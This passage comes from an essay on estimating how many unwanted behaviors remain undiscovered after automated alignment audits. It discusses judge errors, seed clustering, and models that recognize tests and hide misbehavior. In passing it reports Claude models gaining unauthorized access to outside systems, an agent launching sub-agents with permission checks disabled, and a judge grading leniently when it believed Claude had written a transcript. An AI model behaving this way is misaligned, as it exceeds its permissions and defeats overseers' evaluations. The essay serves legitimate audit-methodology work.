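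No developer seems to have published a saturation estimate or a stopping rule for such an audit. Petri's turn limit ends a single conversation, but whoever runs the audit sets its total size by choosing the number of seeds and how many times to repeat each. Mowshowitz raises a similar problem with the biology tests for version 5.2, asking what higher result would have triggered the next risk threshold.

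Anthropic lists blind spots in the September card, describing the audit's coverage of very long tasks and of scenarios with several agents as relatively thin. It also had an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, compare a draft of the assessment with internal discussions. Mythos 5 wrote that the list of blind spots left out gaps such as thin coverage of certain rare but serious behaviors. Anthropic replied that the main internal discussion was about behaviors so rare that no feasible number of investigations could characterize them well. It considers this an inherent limitation of behavioral evaluations.

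### An invented audit

The numbers in this example are invented. An auditor runs 1,000 conversations, ten from each of 100 seed instructions, and the judge reports 40 distinct unwanted behaviors. Eighteen of these appeared in exactly one conversation and six in exactly two. The estimated discovery probability is 18/1,000, or 1.8%, and Chao's formula gives 40 + 18²/(2 × 6) = 67 behaviors in total.

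Both figures are rough. The approximate interval from Chang and colleagues puts the discovery probability between 0.7% and 2.9%. If four behaviors instead of six had appeared exactly twice, the estimated total would have been about 80, and with eight it would have been about 60. If a conversation can show several behaviors, 1.8% is strictly an estimate of the coverage rate. To estimate the discovery probability, Lee and Böhme would count the conversations that contain a singleton. If there were 12, the estimate would be 1.2%.

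Suppose a person reads the conversations behind the 18 singletons and finds that ten are judge errors. That leaves 30 real behaviors and eight singletons, so the estimated total falls to about 35.

Another problem is that conversations from the same seed resemble each other. A behavior may have appeared in five conversations only because one seed provoked it repeatedly. Suppose 30 of the original 40 behaviors appeared under only one seed and five appeared under two. If each seed counts as one draw, there are only 100 draws, so the factor (n − 1)/n in Chao's formula has a small effect. The estimated total is 40 + 0.99 × 30²/(2 × 5), or about 129, and each new seed should reveal 30/100 = 0.3 new behaviors.

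| Sampling unit | Judge errors removed? | Behaviors seen | Seen once, twice | Estimated total | New behaviors expected from one more unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | no | 40 | 18, 6 | 67 | 0.018 |
| Conversation | yes | 30 | 8, 6 | 35 | 0.008 |
| Seed | no | 40 | 30, 5 | 129 | 0.3 |
| Seed | yes | 30 | 20, 5 | 70 | 0.2 |

The last row nearly matches the first because the two errors happen to cancel.

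The estimate of 67 covers the behaviors that these 100 seeds would eventually reveal, while the estimate of 129 covers those that all seeds from the same source would reveal. Ten more conversations with the old seeds should show about 0.18 new behaviors, compared with 0.3 for ten conversations with a new seed, so the auditor should write new seeds before repeating old ones.

The higher estimate also requires the seeds to be a random sample from some larger supply. Bloom with fixed settings provides such a sample, but a list brainstormed by a few people does not, because their next 100 ideas may be quite unlike their first 100.

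### Which findings count as the same behavior

Each of Petri's 35 scoring dimensions can serve as a species that counts as present in a conversation when its score reaches some threshold. There can then be at most 35 species, so the estimate of the total cannot include a behavior that nobody thought to define. The choice of threshold also changes the counts. A behavior that scores 6 in one conversation, 4 in another and lower in the rest is a singleton if the threshold is 5 and a doubleton if it is 4.

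Alternatively, the judge can describe each finding in its own words, with the descriptions grouped afterwards. This can capture behaviors nobody anticipated, but the total then depends on the grouping, as it did for Spangher and colleagues' prompt instructions. In the invented audit, suppose six of the 18 singletons are really three behaviors, each described in two ways. Merging them leaves 37 behaviors, 12 singletons and nine doubletons, and the estimated total drops from 67 to 45. Splitting one behavior into several makes the estimate too high, and wrongly merging different behaviors usually makes it too low.

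Real findings can be just as ambiguous. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts cases into four categories. One is working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or fee, and another is using URL shorteners to get around a web-fetching tool's limits. An auditor could reasonably call both "circumventing a restriction" and count three categories instead of four.

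An auditor can keep the grouping consistent by writing the rules before the audit and not changing them. Meridian Labs gives similar advice for scores, because two runs can't be compared if the rubric changes between them. But the level of detail in the rules may still be wrong, so the auditor should report the estimate for both a fine and a coarse grouping.

### Errors by the judge

False alarms raise the estimates. If the judge wrongly reports a behavior in one conversation out of 100 and describes it differently each time, the estimated discovery probability will stay at 1% or more no matter how long the audit runs. Fixing this takes relatively little work, because only the rare findings need checking. In the invented audit, the singletons come from 18 conversations and the doubletons from at most 12, so a person has to read no more than 30 of the 1,000.

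Missed behaviors are harder to deal with. If the judge never recognizes some type of behavior, that type is missing from the counts and the estimated total is too low. A person can read a random sample of the conversations that the judge considered clean. But even if all 100 conversations in a sample are clean, the rule of three still allows misses in up to 3% of the conversations judged clean. That could be nearly 30 conversations, more than the number of singletons.

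Meridian Labs recommends the strongest available judge because the noise from a weaker one can hide real differences between target models. But a strong judge can still be biased. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. Using judges from several companies, as in *Petri 2.0*, helps if their errors differ, but models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

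Two of Petri's settings also affect the counts. When an auditor repeats a seed, Petri averages the scores by default, so four scores of 1 and one of 9 become 2.6, and a behavior that appeared once may go unnoticed. Taking the maximum instead would keep that behavior visible. The auditor should also exclude conversations in which the auditing agent failed to carry out the scenario. If 200 of the 1,000 conversations failed and contained none of the singletons, the discovery probability would be 18/800, or 2.25%.

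### Conversations that are not independent

Treating conversations from the same seed as independent makes the estimate too low for anyone who wants to know what new scenarios would reveal. The simplest remedy is to run one conversation per seed and use more seeds. Anthropic's 2,300 sessions from about 1,150 scenarios are already close to this, averaging two per scenario. If an audit repeats seeds, the auditor can calculate the estimate once with conversations as the sampling unit and once with seeds. Researchers have proposed the same kind of check for fuzzing. A large difference, such as 67 versus 129, shows that behaviors cluster by seed.

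More seeds don't help if the auditing agent has the same habits in every scenario. An agent that always becomes polite after a refusal will never find out how the target responds to persistent anger. *Petri 2.0* used agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 with the same seeds. An auditor with a list of the behaviors each agent found could estimate the total by capture-recapture, but the published results give only average scores. Even with those lists, the estimate would probably be too low because the agents shared seeds and judges.

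### A search that learns from its finds

Rolling back a conversation is a kind of adaptation, but it doesn't bias the estimate if every conversation starts afresh and the auditor counts all of its branches as one conversation. Each draw is then one run of the agent's whole procedure, including its changes of approach after a refusal, and every draw follows the same procedure.

Adaptive bias arises when findings from one conversation influence the next. An auditor who reads the first 200 conversations and writes new seeds about the most promising ones is searching adaptively, as a greybox fuzzer does. The estimate can then be too low or too high, depending on how recently the search reached a new area.

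Revising seeds before the audit doesn't cause this problem, because the formulas still work if the final list stays fixed. Anthropic recommends testing draft seeds on a few models, including older ones that misbehave more readily, then reading the transcripts and revising the seeds. But this process favors seeds that provoke behaviors seen in earlier models, so a low discovery probability may partly reflect a lack of seeds that could provoke new behaviors.

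### A target that changes during the audit

Developers often test several snapshots of a model during training. If an auditor pools conversations from all of them, the list of known behaviors will include some that the final model no longer has, and the counts for behaviors that emerged late will be too small. The resulting estimate can be too high or too low. The auditor can avoid this error by using only conversations with the final snapshot and starting again after any further training.

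An estimate applies only to the configuration the auditor tested, including the safeguards around the model. When Fable 5.1's classifiers block a request, an older model may answer instead. Anthropic found this combination slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the older models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. In *Petri 2.0*, Anthropic tested its own and OpenAI's models without extended thinking to draw out more varied behavior, so the results may not hold for the same models with thinking turned on.

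### Models that recognize the test

A target that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use. Suppose a behavior would appear in 0.3% of the audit's conversations if the target took them for real use. An audit of 1,000 conversations would then have a 5% chance of missing it. If the target recognizes nine tests out of ten and suppresses the behavior in those, the chance of missing it rises to 74%. If the target recognizes every test and suppresses the behavior each time, the audit will never find it. In both cases of suppression, the estimated number of undiscovered behaviors is likely to be too low, and auditors can't tell why from the counts.

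To make the audits more realistic in *Petri 2.0*, Anthropic rewrote the seeds and added a classifier that flags implausible messages for the auditing agent to revise before they reach the target. With both changes, Claude models' awareness of being tested fell by a median of 47.3%. Anthropic tuned the changes to reduce the awareness that models state in their reasoning, and did not know how much the changes reduced unstated awareness. It also found a notable increase in stated awareness from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro.

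For most target models, the rate of misbehavior stayed about the same after these changes. Recognizing the test may have made little difference to their behavior, or they may still have recognized the more realistic tests without saying so. Several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, but transcripts suggested that they had overlooked opportunities that were now less obvious. Making an audit more realistic can therefore make each conversation less productive, even though the results are more relevant.

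More recently, Anthropic examined Mythos 5.1's internal activity and found that the model sometimes recognized an evaluation without mentioning it, which confirms that stated awareness is only part of the problem. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among the limitations of its risk assessment, the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes a partial remedy. Dish runs the target inside a real coding product, such as Claude Code or Codex CLI, with the product's actual system prompt and tools. This removes some clues that a conversation is a test, but the auditing agent still has to invent a user and a reason for the work.

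A model can also wrongly believe that its environment is simulated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

#### Scenarios that differ from real use

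Even if the target never recognizes a test, the 1.8% in the invented audit is not the chance that a user will encounter a new behavior. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas can interpret their estimate that way only because their draws are users. An audit's draws come from its seeds, and Anthropic calls the share of seeds that could provoke a given behavior "largely arbitrary". If the auditor added 1,000 conversations about recipes and found nothing new in them, the estimated discovery probability would halve to 0.9% without any change in the model, while Chao's estimate would still be 67. Sampling scenarios from real traffic would reduce this problem but leave even fewer conversations in which serious misbehavior is likely.

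### When rare behaviors do the most harm

The estimators weight every behavior equally, so flattering a user and breaking into a company's computers each count as one species. A low discovery probability is reassuring only if the undiscovered behaviors are no more harmful than the known ones, and there is reason to doubt this.

Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 tried to launch other agents with permission checks disabled in fewer than one in 100,000 monitored completions from internal use. If a behavior appeared in one in 100,000 audit conversations, an audit of 2,300 conversations would have a 2.3% chance of finding it. A 95% chance would require about 300,000 conversations.

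The cybersecurity incidents were even harder to find. Anthropic identified three after scanning about 141,000 transcripts. That scan missed a set of transcripts with internet access, which later turned out to contain the fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the search. This review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. All four occurred in evaluations built by one partner, so they were presumably much more common in that setting than the overall average suggests. An audit without a similar scenario could run indefinitely without finding such an incident.

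An auditor can make separate estimates for each level of severity, but there may be little data for the most serious. If the invented audit found no severe behavior, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.3% on its probability per conversation, which still allows up to 3,000 occurrences in a million similar conversations. For severe behaviors that someone can describe in advance, a targeted search or a forecast from elicitation probabilities is more useful than counting species.

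### A design that gives the estimators their best chance

The auditor can avoid several of these problems by separating finding behaviors from estimating how many are left. Suppose the auditor can run 2,000 conversations. Half could go to an adaptive search that uses every available technique, and half to a random sample in which nothing learned from one conversation affects another. For the random sample, Bloom could generate 1,000 seeds with fixed settings, and the auditing agent would use each seed once on the final version of the model. The auditor would base the estimate only on the random sample.

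Before the audit starts, the auditor should fix the grouping rules, the score threshold, the severity levels and the number of conversations. Fixing the number of conversations avoids the bias from repeated checking. People would then review all the singletons and doubletons, and a random sample of clean conversations.

The adaptive half also provides a test of the random half. If the adaptive search finds 20 serious behaviors and the random sample contains only two of them, this way of sampling rarely reaches the behaviors that matter most. A low discovery probability in the random sample would then be weak evidence that few serious behaviors remain undiscovered.

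#### Checking a forecast

The auditor can also use the first 500 random conversations to forecast how many new behaviors the next 500 will reveal. Suppose the first 500 reveal 29 behaviors, including 14 singletons and four doubletons. Chao's formula then estimates that 14²/(2 × 4) = 24.5 behaviors remain undiscovered, and the formula that Böhme took from ecology predicts that 500 more conversations will reveal about 11 of them.

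This test is weak for a single audit. Chance alone typically shifts the difference between the forecast and the result by about five, so anything from one to 21 new behaviors would be compatible with the forecast. For ten audits of this size, the combined forecast would be 110 and the typical chance error about 16, so the test could detect a consistent bias of about a third. A developer with transcripts from many past audits could run the test without generating new conversations if it had used a fixed set of seeds and could put the conversations in random order.

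A successful forecast would support the estimate for the next 500 conversations, but it would not validate the estimated total, which depends on much rarer behaviors. It also would not reveal a behavior that the judge misses in both halves.

#### Planted behaviors as a control

The auditor should run the same procedure on copies of the model with planted behaviors. This control can show that the procedure misses a type of behavior. If it misses a planted tendency to sabotage code in all 20 attempts, nobody should treat the absence of sabotage in the real audit as evidence that the model lacks that tendency. The control can't establish what share of natural behaviors an audit finds, because recovery rates in AuditBench varied too much with the method of planting.

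#### What the developer could then claim

Suppose the random sample again gives 18 singletons and six doubletons after all the checks. The developer could say that one more conversation has about a 1.8% chance, and probably no more than a 2.9% chance, of showing a behavior not yet on the list. The claim would apply only to this auditing agent, this source of seeds, this judge and this version of the model. Spangher and colleagues similarly limit their estimates to what their sampling process has not yet drawn.

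Even this narrow claim would be useful. If new conversations rarely reveal anything, the developer knows to try a different agent or new kinds of seed instead of running more of the same. The random sample is also good evidence against widespread misbehavior. A behavior that 1% of the generated seeds elicit has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of being missed in 1,000 conversations, as long as the target doesn't hide it and the judge can recognize it.

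### Why a limited claim can still mislead

Most readers of a safety report will not remember the conditions behind a result. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it summarized the automated assessment by calling Mythos 5's level of misaligned behavior "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8". A reader would need the system card to learn how the company had measured it. Readers would probably remember a discovery probability of 1.8% as "the audit found nearly everything".

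Outside experts may not be able to correct this misunderstanding. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say they relied only on the company's internal report and that their review was relatively lightweight. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* also assesses how transparent and verifiable the documentation is, without testing the models. Reviewers who have only the company's documents can't tell whether a low estimate comes from a well-behaved model, a lenient judge or an audit that consisted of 1,000 conversations about recipes.

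Developers may also use the estimate to support a broader conclusion than it justifies. In its August report, Anthropic argues, partly on the basis of its alignment assessment, that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. It separately discusses misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, which it acknowledges may be harder to find than it expects. A random sample of conversations can help with the argument about pervasive misalignment if the target isn't concealing it, but provides almost no evidence about misbehavior that requires a context the seeds never create.

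These are good reasons to be careful about publishing an estimate, but omitting it can also mislead readers. A report that mentions tens of thousands of conversations sounds thorough, but readers can't tell from that number whether the last thousand were still revealing new behaviors. If they were, publishing the discovery probability would make the audit look less complete.

The percentage of behaviors found is a figure to avoid, because it depends on the unit counted and on whether the judge's errors are removed. In the invented audit, it is 60% by conversation and 31% by seed, or 85% and 43% after the judge's errors are removed. A developer could honestly calculate any of the four and would have an incentive to publish the highest. Readers could calculate all four if the developer published the total number of behaviors seen, the number seen exactly once and the number seen exactly twice,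 by conversation and by seed, before and after removing the judge's errors.
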